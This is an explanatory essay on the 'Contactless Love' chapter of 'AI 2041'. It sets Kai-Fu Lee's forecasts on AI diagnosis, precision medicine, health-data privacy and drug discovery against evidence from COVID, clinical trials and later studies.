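# Kai-Fu Lee's "Contactless Love": AI, Healthcare and Pandemics in "AI 2041"

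## The story, its authors and its picture of Shanghai

"Contactless Love" is the fourth chapter of *AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future*, a 2021 book by the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee and the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan. Like the other nine chapters, it pairs a story with a non-fiction commentary. Chen's story is about a frightened young woman in a Shanghai that still lives with COVID in 2041. Lee's commentary covers AI in healthcare, the protein-folding system AlphaFold, robots, and how COVID, in his view, sped up automation. His forecasts are for 2041, so as of December 2026 about a quarter of the forecast period has passed.

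### The authors and the 80 percent claim

Lee worked at Apple and Microsoft and headed Google in China before he turned to investing. His venture capital firm, Sinovation Ventures, managed $3 billion in Chinese technology assets when TIME profiled him in 2023. That July he launched 01.AI, a language-model company. He has a stake in much of what he forecasts. Caixin's *Kai-Fu Lee Says AI Will Soon Reshape Corporate Reporting and Management* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he warned that companies slow to adapt to AI risked becoming obsolete within three years, while 01.AI was trying to sell AI to executives.

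Chen comes from Shantou in Guangdong province and also used to work at Google. He became known for *Waste Tide*, a thriller about an island where people dismantle the world's discarded electronics. Reviewers began calling him the "William Gibson of China", according to Wired (2021). An institute run by Lee's company built an algorithm that writes fiction in his style.

In their introductions to *AI 2041*, Lee and Chen explain how they split the work. Lee first drew up a "technology map" of when each technology would mature, how long it would take to gather the data, how easily firms in each industry could build a product, and which regulations or dilemmas might get in the way. Chen then invented the characters and plots, so the gadgets in "Contactless Love" come from Lee's forecasts.

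Lee writes that the stories rest on technologies with "a greater than 80-percent likelihood of coming to pass" by 2041. Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity’s Many Possible AI Futures*, a review for the magazine The World of Chinese, counts over 70 of these innovations. Lee bases his estimate on four decades in AI research and products, his record as an investor, his work advising governments, and his method of mostly extrapolating from existing technology and avoiding bets on fundamental breakthroughs.

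Lee's 80 percent estimate applies only to the technologies, not to Chen's Shanghai, and he admits that he may have overestimated or underestimated some items. If each of 70 technologies had exactly an 80 percent chance, about 14 should fail to arrive, so a handful of misses would not count against his estimate. The phrase "coming to pass" is a bigger difficulty, because it could mean that AI can do a task (capability), that hospitals and households use it (deployment), or that patients and firms end up better off (outcome). Lee doesn't say which he means, and AI can become capable of a task years before patients or firms benefit.

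The 2024 paperback has a new foreword, which Lee wrote in the summer of 2023, some months after the launch of ChatGPT. He did not change the 80 percent sentence. The foreword is about how fast AI is advancing, and in it Lee compares himself to Tocqueville, who sensed in January 1848 that a revolution was near but had no idea how large it would be. He expects slower change in healthcare, where "strong regulation and compulsory human oversight will remain, at least at first". He still expects AI in an advisory role to produce better diagnoses and treatment plans than a team of specialists, but he doesn't say when.

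Lee's view of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every way, changed more. In the main text of "AI 2041", by Lee and Chen, he doubts that it will arrive by 2041, because it would probably need a dozen more breakthroughs and the field had made one great breakthrough in over sixty years. In 2023 he told TIME that "by some measures, we've already achieved it". His list assumed few or no breakthroughs, so faster progress should make it easier to fulfil, at least in terms of capability.

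### What happens in the story

In *Pandemic Emotions*, Codeluppi (2024) retells the plot while comparing Chen's Chinese text with Emily Jin's English translation. Chen Nan, the heroine, was a child when COVID killed her grandparents, and her fear of infection has grown since. When a case was found at her office, medical staff in protective gear rushed in, sprayed disinfectant and took away the colleagues beside her, and she collapsed. By the time of the story, she has not gone out for three years. She works from home, robots do her chores and errands, and a smart pillow wakes her when her breathing becomes irregular during a nightmare.

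Her boyfriend, García, is a young Brazilian, and their romance takes place in a game world, according to 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*. After two years of waiting, he flies to China without her consent. He knows she will not come out for a visit, so as soon as he reaches the Shanghai airport he pretends to go into hospital with complications of COVID.

It works, and she sets out across the city. The thought of the subway makes her feel she is about to suffocate. Worse, after three years indoors, she has never had the chip under the skin that people now need to enter many places, including the hospital. The chip holds a person's health data and serves as a vaccine passport. She gets a fake, and a building's alarm goes off. Then her phone shows an update to García's digital medical record saying that he is getting worse fast. When she finds out that he was never ill, she is furious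 with him for "treating this like a game". In the last part of the story, the two embrace through two layers of sealed protective suit while an alarm shrieks in her earbuds because he has come within a metre.

Most of the devices in this plot work as their makers intended, but the results are still bad. The robots that bring everything to Chen Nan's door also allow her phobia to last three years. The chip meant to keep infection out of the hospital keeps her out too, only because the system has no data on her. She immediately believes a false medical record on her phone. The distance alarm is accurate, but she has to ignore it to get her life back.

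Lee has presented a very similar day as good news. In a 2020 essay, he imagined waking with a sore throat in 2035 and getting a diagnosis, the offer of a video call with his doctor and a drone delivery of medicine, all without leaving the house. In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, Wolfe says that Lee writes about potential while Chen uncovers potential problems, though he adds that Lee is quick to acknowledge those problems in his afterwords. Lee also wants doctors and nurses to spend more of their time consoling patients, according to the same 2020 essay, so he is not advocating a life without people. Chen does not object to the medicine, and in his story the protective suits make the embrace possible. His doubt is about convenience and its effect on someone who already has a reason to hide.

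The English translation, which came out a year before the Chinese original, presents a slightly different Chen Nan. Codeluppi shows that it repeatedly turns her feelings into symptoms. In Chen's version she sits up as if from an electric shock and weeps, while in Jin's her blood turns to ice. When Chen describes her pale face and racing heart at the office, Jin adds that the scene was "triggering her PTSD". Codeluppi finds the effect colder. It also makes Chen Nan's fear look more like an illness and less like an understandable response to the city she lives in.

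### A "B minus" for AI in 2020

Lee had graded AI's real performance against COVID before the book appeared. The grade comes from the same 2020 essay, *Covid-19 Will Accelerate the AI Health Care Revolution*, which he wrote for WIRED and which Caixin carries in both Chinese and English. AI had not had a good four months, he wrote, and he would give it "a 'B minus' at best". Health systems were complicated, hierarchical and slow to change. Nobody had prepared for a pandemic. The crucial reason, for Lee, was that AI developers "did not have the data to deliver the solutions". (The essay also praises the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine. Only the Chinese version mentions that Sinovation had invested in it.)

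He opened with the success of BlueDot, a Toronto company whose software scans reports for signs of infectious disease. On New Year's Eve, it flagged a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan, nine days before the World Health Organization's public statement. He also counted contact alerts in South Korea as a success. Nine out of ten people there were getting messages that warned them when they were near a confirmed case. He hoped that, with enough data, AI could learn what is normal for a person and for a population, notice departures from it, and catch an outbreak at the start. In that future, a new coronavirus "could be tracked, traced, intercepted, and cut off before it got going".

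The policy researcher Alex Engler was much less impressed that spring. In the Brookings Institution's *A guide to healthy skepticism of artificial intelligence and coronavirus*, he judged AI's effect on the outbreak to be "probably small", much smaller than that of data reporting, telemedicine and ordinary diagnostic tests. He pointed out that the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, an alert service run by human volunteers, had put out a notice before BlueDot, on 30 December, and that Chinese officials reportedly knew of the virus from laboratory tests by the 26th. He credited BlueDot with the more modest achievement of modelling where the virus would spread, down to individual zip codes, work that California's governor had praised.

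Engler also distrusted the accuracy figures that companies were publishing. Alibaba said its software could diagnose COVID from chest scans with 96 percent accuracy, a figure Lee repeated. Engler gave the example of a group of 100 people in which 90 are healthy and 10 have COVID. Software that clears all 90 healthy people but finds only 6 of the 10 patients would be 96 percent accurate, even though it missed 40 percent of the infected.

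Lee and Engler hardly differ on data. Engler also thought that AI could not predict a new pandemic without records of earlier ones. Mind Matters' *Can AI Save Us from COVID-19?* quotes the economist Wim Naudé, who complained in April 2020 that there was too little data and too much noise in it. Lee and Engler disagree about early warning, and Engler has the stronger argument. If laboratories and volunteers already knew about the outbreak, a faster algorithm would have gained a day or so at most. Time was lost between someone knowing and someone acting. Lee half concedes this when he writes that warning systems need to be connected to a response and that this "appeared to be a shortcoming" in the first days. His hope of stopping the next virus early therefore depends on governments sharing bad news quickly, which better software cannot make them do.

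Engler also worried about side effects. South Korea's alerts gave neighbours details of a patient's travel. Cameras that screen for fever at a door can be wrong about up to 90 percent of the people they flag. China's use of technology to approve or deny each person's access to public space was of "exceptional concern" to him.

### The real Shanghai

That technology was the health code, a red, yellow or green signal on a phone that showed a person's infection risk and controlled where they could go. Chinese cities began using it in February 2020, so Chen had a working model for the chip in his story.

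Shanghai soon went through something harsher than the story depicts. On 28 March 2022, six months after the book came out, the city began a lockdown in two stages, the east first and the west from 1 April. Most of its roughly 25 million residents spent April and much of May shut in their homes or compounds, and the general lockdown was lifted only on 1 June. Many households ran short of food. Neighbours pooled bulk orders in phone chats, and couriers, volunteers and workers in white protective suits, rather than robots, made the deliveries. The bigger difference is that Chen Nan stays in because she is afraid to go out, whereas in 2022 the authorities confined people who wanted to leave.

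The health code also failed in a way that does not appear in the story. In June 2022, people who were trying to recover frozen savings from rural banks in Henan province found that their codes had turned red, which stopped them from travelling to protest. Officials in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, had assigned red codes to more than 1,300 depositors who posed no infection risk. The city punished five officials.

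On 7 December 2022 the central government dropped most of its zero-COVID policy and told local authorities to stop checking health codes except in places such as hospitals, care homes and schools. On 13 December the national travel-history app went offline, and the state phone companies said they would delete its data. Local governments handled their own codes differently, and Shanghai's survives as a general pass for city services such as public transport and libraries. So far the story has been right that the virus would persist but wrong that checks at the door would continue.

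Sebastian Zhao wrote in the Hong Kong Review of Books in June 2022 that the plot "somewhat prophetically" predicted Shanghai's strict controls, data-based tracking and neighbourhood management, but much of that was already in place when Chen was writing. In October 2021, Robbins listed the story's health-code restrictions and its fear of a long pandemic and added "(sound familiar?)". The scene at the hospital door is a better case for prophecy, because Chen saw that such a system does the most harm to people whose paperwork is missing. On 1 January 2022, a hospital in Xi'an kept a heavily pregnant woman waiting outside because her COVID test was out of date, and she lost the baby.

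In *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, a review for the magazine Blood Knife, Hernandez accuses the whole book of preferring "AI boosterism" to real inquiry. The charge has some merit. Chen told Haime (2022), in *Chen Qiufan on Science Fiction as a Weapon of Storytelling*, that he and Lee decided at the outset to make the book positive, and Lee invests in the industry it describes. But Hernandez takes his examples from other chapters, mainly the ones on jobs and money, and never discusses "Contactless Love", which fits the charge poorly.

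Robbins has a more exact complaint. He writes that the book leaves "unimaginable, or at least unspeakable" the prospect of powerful AI in the hands of corrupt and self-serving tyrants. Chen Nan is shut out because she never got a chip, whereas the officials in Zhengzhou shut people out on purpose. Chen Qiufan was blunter in conversation. In February 2022, seven weeks before the lockdown of his own city began, Haime asked him about the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. He answered that governments all over the world were growing more powerful, that emergencies were "pushing people to give up their rights to the state", and that he saw no alternative for now, especially during the pandemic.

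## Diagnosis and personalised treatment

Lee blamed AI's "B minus" in 2020 mainly on missing data. His medical forecast for 2041 describes what he expects once that data is available. He set out the forecast most directly in a TechCrunch essay published when the book came out.

Lee argues in *The next healthcare revolution will have AI at its center* that diagnostic AI "will surpass all but the best doctors in the next 20 years" and will fit treatment to each patient. He reasons that AI improves with more data, and that patient records, radiology scans, readings from wearable devices and "multiomics" (measurements of a person's genes, proteins and other molecules) are all becoming digital. Software can also study billions of cases and their outcomes and keep up with every new drug and study, which he says no doctor can do.

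In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, an excerpt from the book published in TIME, Lee (2021) expects the revolution to start with radiology, pathology and drug discovery. AI for general practitioners will come later, "one disease at a time", until it covers everything. Because lives are at stake, doctors will at first use AI as one tool among others, or clinics will rely on it only where there is no doctor. This order follows from his view that AI beats people at tasks within a single domain, such as looking for a tumour on a scan, whereas a family doctor's work spans several.

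In the WIRED essay that Caixin carries, the end point is an imagined scene from 2035 in which Lee has a sore throat. A sensor in the bathroom mirror takes his temperature as he brushes his teeth. His AI assistant finds something abnormal in his saliva, asks for a finger-prick blood test, and diagnoses one of that season's two flus by the time the coffee is ready.

### Does more data make better diagnoses?

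Alibaba's COVID scan reader, which Lee cited in 2020, is weak evidence for his argument. The company trained it on more than 5,000 confirmed cases. Hundreds of research groups were building similar software at the time. In March 2021, six months before the book appeared, Roberts and colleagues reviewed the results in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*. They found 2,212 papers from the first ten months of 2020 and narrowed them to 62 that were documented well enough to assess. None of the models in those papers was fit for clinical use.

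The faults were mostly in the data. Some groups took their COVID scans from adults and their comparison scans from a public collection of children aged one to five, so the software could score well by telling adults from children. Others merged public collections without noticing that they overlapped, then tested their software on images it had already seen. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave and colleagues trained models that did almost perfectly on X-rays from familiar sources and much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The models had relied on things like the text markers in the corner of the film. Wynants and colleagues found the same weakness beyond imaging. In the last update of their BMJ review, they rated 545 of 606 models for predicting the course of COVID at high risk of bias.

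Alibaba reported the 96 percent figure itself, so these reviews don't directly refute it. They do show that more data helps, as Lee's second step assumes, only when it comes from the kind of patients the software will be used on and includes reliable diagnoses. Nobody has such data in the first months of a pandemic.

The argument holds up well when the records are better. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler and colleagues (2025) trained models on the medical histories of 118 million American patients, from a database run by the records company Epic. The models learned to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. Larger models trained on more events did steadily better, and they matched or beat task-specific software on most of 78 tasks.

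General language models were a bigger surprise, because they became able to diagnose a broad range of diseases in a way Lee had not described. They learned mainly from text, including textbooks and journals, and came to handle thousands of conditions at once, without developers having to add diseases one by one or wait for billions of linked cases and outcomes. Lee knew about the advances behind these models but did not apply them to medicine. In *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, a 2021 interview for the magazine Noema, he told Gardels that models such as GPT-3 no longer needed an expert to label every example and that they improved as developers added data and computing power.

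### AI against doctors

Microsoft ran the most ambitious comparison so far, which Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced in October, on the day Science published the paper. Earlier medical AI typically received all of a patient's symptoms, test results and images at once and produced a diagnosis. The new system, MAI-DxO, has to gather this information itself, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. It chooses what to ask about the patient's history and what to examine, orders tests, reads the results, revises its hypotheses and decides whether to order more tests. A controlling program, the "orchestrator", runs this process as a discussion among a simulated panel of clinical experts.

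The test had two sets of cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores.

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the second set, which had more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent. A version tuned to save money still diagnosed 81 percent of the hard cases correctly, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

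The physicians were generalists working alone. In practice such patients go to specialists or to a team, as Sizov (2026) points out on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, and Microsoft tested neither. I would therefore give more weight to the emergency cases, where a generalist is the right comparison and the gap is still 33 points. Sizov also reports that much of the improvement came from the underlying language models, and that the orchestrator added to it. The best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so most of the ability shown comes from general-purpose models that any hospital can pay to use.

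A second study in Science used real patients' records. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model cases from the hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points from arrival to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that, with the sparse notes available at arrival, the model was right or close in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians. The model was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times.

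In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but objected to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in its press release. He objected because the model had offered second opinions on paper and had not managed any patients. It also worked only from text, whereas a doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating.

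Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found another weakness when they tested 21 general models on 29 standard cases, releasing the information in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time but did badly at the differential, the list of other illnesses that might explain the symptoms. Doctors use that list to decide what to test for, so if it is short or careless, they can miss a rare but dangerous illness. MAI-DxO's simulated panel looks like a partial remedy because it keeps several hypotheses open while it orders tests.

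Lee's forecast of AI's diagnostic capability has come true about fifteen years early, though not in the way he expected. When given a written case and the results of the tests it selects, the best AI now outscores most generalist doctors at diagnosis.

### Into the clinic

Deployment has followed Lee's order much more closely. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. A good example of "one disease at a time" is the software it authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease from a photograph of the retina in ordinary clinics with no eye specialist to read the image.

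AI is reaching general practice through doctors' phones. *Have a thorny medical question?* (Lohr, 2026) describes OpenEvidence, a start-up whose app answers clinical questions about diagnosis and treatment, and shows an emergency doctor at Mount Sinai in New York using it. The company said in 2025 that more than 40 percent of American physicians logged in every day. This is the stage at which AI is "one tool at doctors' disposal", and reaching it did not require redesigning hospitals.

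In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The state already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. In Lee's sore-throat scene, set in 2035, a human doctor still prescribes the paracetamol.

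Parts of that scene's home assistant also exist. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. The obstacle may be the conversation between user and chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,300 British adults written medical scenarios and had some of them consult a chatbot. The models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. The chatbot users left out details the model needed, or missed the right answer when it came. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably ask better questions. Still, the result makes Lee's mirror and saliva test look more sensible than they first seem,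 because sensors can detect a fever that a patient might forget to mention.

In April 2021, the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng predicted that AI wouldn't transform healthcare until the 2030s (Stanford HAI, *2 Stanford experts say AI won’t transform healthcare until the 2030s*, 2021). That still looks about right if transforming healthcare means changing how most patients get their care.

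### Are patients better off?

The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, in the field Lee put first. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, two radiologists read each mammogram in the standard group. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious spots for them. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening, and did not raise more false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

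Interval cancers were the hardest to reduce. Doctors diagnose these between two screenings, often because the last screening missed them. They were 12 percent less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial shows that Swedish clinics can use AI to cut the work of reading scans by nearly half without harming women, and that they find more cancers. It will take years to find out whether fewer women die.

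The largest test in general practice took place in Nairobi. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, followed nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics, where an OpenAI model checked some clinicians' notes and flagged possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. At follow-up, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were no better, a difference that again could be due to chance. Most clinic patients recover anyway, so even a real improvement in care is hard to detect in their health.

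MAI-DxO has no results of this kind yet. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will talk to the system while physicians assess them independently, but it has given no start date, according to EconoTimes.

Radiologists have kept their jobs, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, found that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that average pay was 48 percent higher than in 2015. She explains that radiologists are still in demand because reading images takes up only about a third of their time, and because doctors order more scans when scans get faster and cheaper. Both reasons could weaken if software starts to sign off reports by itself.

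### Rubber-stamping

Lee told Gardels that AI must start as a "mere assistant", with its advice treated as one more piece of data and a human making the final decision. He expects that over 20 to 25 years, as doctors notice how good the tools have become, they will start "rubber-stamping decisions made by AI" and may even be afraid to overrule it. He thinks people in general will then have to decide whether to entrust their lives to AI.

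Some doctors already defer to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80 percent right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got only 20 percent right and the most experienced 46 percent.

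Doctors' skills may also fade once they work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed in the same months, but a drop of six points is large.

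The fear of overruling AI is rational, at least in America. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the case, 56 percent sided with the patient, compared with 73 percent when jurors learned that an AI had flagged the bleed.

There is also good evidence that doctors ignore AI advice they should follow. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 as they worked through difficult cases. Access made little difference, as physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

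These findings fit together if deference depends more on the doctor's habits and confidence than on the AI's accuracy. If so, Lee's prediction that doctors will gradually defer to AI as it improves is too simple. An inexperienced doctor may accept a bad tool's advice this year while a senior one rejects a good tool's. Lee's date is probably too late as well. He also imagined doctors drifting into deference, whereas Utah has scheduled the doctor's withdrawal in stages. I think the schedule is safer, because somebody has to count the errors before the next stage begins.

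### Precision medicine

Lee uses this term in two ways. In the book excerpt it means treatment tailored to one patient from their medical history, family history and DNA, in place of a blockbuster drug for everyone. In Noema he applies it to an AI that proposes diagnosis and treatment for specific cases, which is close to what any good doctor does. Only the stricter meaning makes a forecast worth testing. (Part of it, drugs designed for small groups of patients, depends on drug discovery.)

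Much of precision medicine is routine, and most of it needs no AI. Since 1998 doctors have given the breast cancer drug trastuzumab to women whose tumours make too much of the protein HER2. A gene test identifies HIV patients who should avoid the drug abacavir because they risk a severe reaction. These treatment decisions use single markers and simple rules, and they help fewer people than the publicity suggests. Haslam and colleagues (2021) estimated that in 2020 about 14 percent of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genes, and that about 7 percent would respond to one.

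AI can find patterns that no single marker captures. Spratt and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, trained software on biopsy slides and a few clinical measurements to predict which men would benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation. They tested it on data from an earlier trial of 1,594 patients. In the third of men predicted to benefit, hormone therapy cut the risk of the cancer spreading by about two thirds. The others got no clear benefit, so they could have avoided the hot flushes and muscle loss that the therapy causes. A commercial version is on sale in the United States.

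That study worked because its data came from randomised trials. Lee's argument about data is weakest here. To choose between two drugs for a patient, the software must estimate how that patient would do on each, but a medical record shows only what happened on the one they took. Doctors also do not choose drugs at random. They tend to give the stronger drug to sicker people, which can make it look harmful, and adding more records with the same bias does not correct this.

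Even a model trained on clinical trial data may not work for patients outside that trial. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud and colleagues (2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which people with schizophrenia would improve. Their models did well within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance on patients from other trials. Progress depends on running more trials and pooling their data, which is slow and expensive, so I think this will probably be the last of Lee's medical forecasts to come true.

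### Whose data?

All of this needs health records, and Lee thinks it irresponsible to keep useful ones isolated from one another. He expects technology to solve the privacy problem, and puts most hope in federated learning. A central server sends a copy of a model to each hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and returns only the model's changed settings, so the records never leave the hospital. The server averages these settings, sends out the improved model, and repeats the process. The book excerpt adds homomorphic encryption, which lets software process data while it stays encrypted, and secure chips, which decrypt data only within the chip. Lee admits that all three methods still had technical problems in 2021, but expects significant progress over twenty years.

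Federated learning had its best demonstration during COVID. Dayan and colleagues (2021) trained a model across 20 institutions worldwide to predict how much oxygen a COVID patient would need, using a chest X-ray, blood tests and vital signs. It performed 16 percent better on average than models trained at a single site, and it was also more accurate at hospitals whose data had not been used in training. The method corrected the faults Roberts and colleagues had described, but few hospitals have adopted it. Teo and colleagues (2024), in *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 612 studies and found that only 5.2 percent involved real-life use.

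The large collections have been built in an older way, by pooling records in one place. Epic's database, which underlies the models that predict a patient's next medical event, holds the records of about 300 million people with their names removed. Governments that have tried something similar have sometimes lost public support. In the summer of 2021, while Lee's book was being printed, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health data after the National Health Service announced that it would collect records from family doctors, and the government postponed the plan. Federated learning would have met one of their objections, that the records would leave the doctor's surgery. Many also wanted to know which companies would use the data and who would profit, which no method of encryption would reveal.

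## Drug and vaccine discovery

Lee expected drug discovery to be one of AI's first successes in medicine, because privacy and professional habit hinder it much less. He told Gardels that it was "the easy, low-hanging fruit". AI would search through molecules, diseases and the records of past drugs to propose candidates for testing. Companies would then run the same clinical trials as before, and doctors would prescribe drugs in the same way. He also expected research to become cheap enough for companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, and several drugs for a common disease to suit different kinds of patients.

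### Four steps from virus to drug

In his commentary, Lee divides the discovery of an antiviral drug into four steps. Scientists derive the sequence of a viral protein from the virus's genetic material, find the protein's three-dimensional shape, identify a target on that shape, and then generate molecules that might act on the target and select the best. One such protein is the coronavirus's main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to multiply.

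Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, which is about 30,000 letters long, on 11 January 2020. Each group of three letters specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins, so a computer can translate the genome in seconds. One stretch codes for the main protease, a chain of 306 amino acids. The virus makes many of its proteins as one long strand, which the protease cuts into working proteins.

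The second step, and the only one that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold covers, is to find out how the chain folds. AlphaFold compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold combines many such clues with what it has learned from known structures. It can do in under an hour what once took years in the laboratory, according to Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery. But only if we can trust it*. Researchers didn't need AlphaFold for the main protease, because a team in Shanghai measured the enzyme's shape with X-rays within weeks.

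The folded protease has a groove that grips the strand, and two amino acids in the groove cut it. The groove is the target because a molecule lodged there blocks the enzyme. In the last step, a generative model proposes molecules that might fit. Other programs score them for how tightly they would bind, how toxic they might be and how hard they would be to make, and chemists synthesize the most promising ones.

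Researchers still have to test the resulting candidate in cells and animals, and then in people. Phase 1 trials test safety, phase 2 trials measure early signs of benefit, and phase 3 trials test whether the candidate works in large groups.

AlphaFold has improved since Lee wrote. *Progress in AI-Driven Drug Research and Development* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025) rates AlphaFold 2, the version in the commentary, as comparable in accuracy to experiments. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including drugs, so it helps with the later steps too. That year Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. The World Economic Forum (2025) calls protein folding a landmark but adds that drug development still has no equivalent of Moore's law, the steady doubling that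 made computer chips cheap.

### The molecules of February 2020

Lee's main example in his 2020 essay was Insilico Medicine, then based in Hong Kong. On 5 February 2020, less than four weeks after the virus's genome was released, the company published AI-designed molecules that targeted the main protease. Lee took this as a sign of "an era of faster and cheaper cures", in the wording of Caixin's English text. His firm had invested in Insilico in 2019, so he had a financial interest in the company.

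None of those molecules became a medicine. By August 2022 Insilico had a "brand-new" candidate against the same protease, according to the Tsinghua University report *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in New Drug Development* (Zhu and An, 2022). The wording suggests the company had moved on from its first designs. Insilico did not take any COVID drug as far as phase 3 trials.

Pfizer's chemists began with a compound the company had made in 2003 against the related SARS virus. In July 2020 they first made nirmatrelvir, the active ingredient of Paxlovid, which blocks the same groove that Insilico's designs targeted. In a trial of more than 2,000 unvaccinated people at high risk, Paxlovid cut hospital admissions and deaths by almost 90 percent, and American regulators authorised it in December 2021. Insilico had published its designs five months before nirmatrelvir existed, but Pfizer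 had a better starting compound and the money to run large trials quickly.

AI's clearest success with a COVID drug came from repurposing an existing one. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI searched a large database of medical findings for existing drugs that might help, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In the later RECOVERY trial, about half of more than 8,000 hospital patients in Britain received baricitinib, and it cut deaths by about 13 percent. Doctors could try it so soon because it had already passed safety trials for arthritis.

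### Why most candidates fail

Lee knew that design was a small part of drug development. In the same essay, he wrote that failed trials account for "a huge part" of the cost of a new treatment, and he hoped that machine learning would predict how human cells respond to a compound. The question is whether AI can reduce these failures as well as speed up design.

Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company Insitro, doubts that most AI work addresses the main reason drugs fail. In *How AI will accelerate biomedical research and discovery*, a 2025 Microsoft podcast, she says that 90 percent of molecules tested in people fail, usually because the target was wrong. The molecule does what it was designed to do, but this doesn't help patients. She adds that drug companies are already quite good at making molecules, and that most AI effort has gone into this because it is a well-defined problem. Chemists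 find out within a year or two whether a molecule blocks a protein, but they learn whether blocking it helps anyone only at the end of a clinical trial.

Her point also exposes a gap in the four steps. In the commentary, the target is a spot on a protein that scientists have already chosen. That choice is fairly easy for a virus, because it has few proteins and researchers know which ones it can't do without. In a human disease such as lung scarring or dementia, the cause could be any of thousands of proteins, or several at once.

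The best early count, Jayatunga and colleagues' *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), supports Koller. It found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, the first main test of whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. AI seems to produce safer, more predictable molecules, but ten trials are too few to rule out an advantage in phase 2 as well.

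The difference matters for Lee's "faster and cheaper cures". If one candidate in ten succeeds, a company has to test ten on average to get one drug. If it designs each one in half the time, it still has to pay for nine failures. Raising the success rate to one in five would halve the number of candidates it has to test, even if design got no faster. Koller's company uses machine learning to choose targets by combining genetic data, scans and measurements of cells. Its first new target for the nerve disease ALS looks promising in cells, but she says she can't tell whether it will work in a human.

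### Rentosertib

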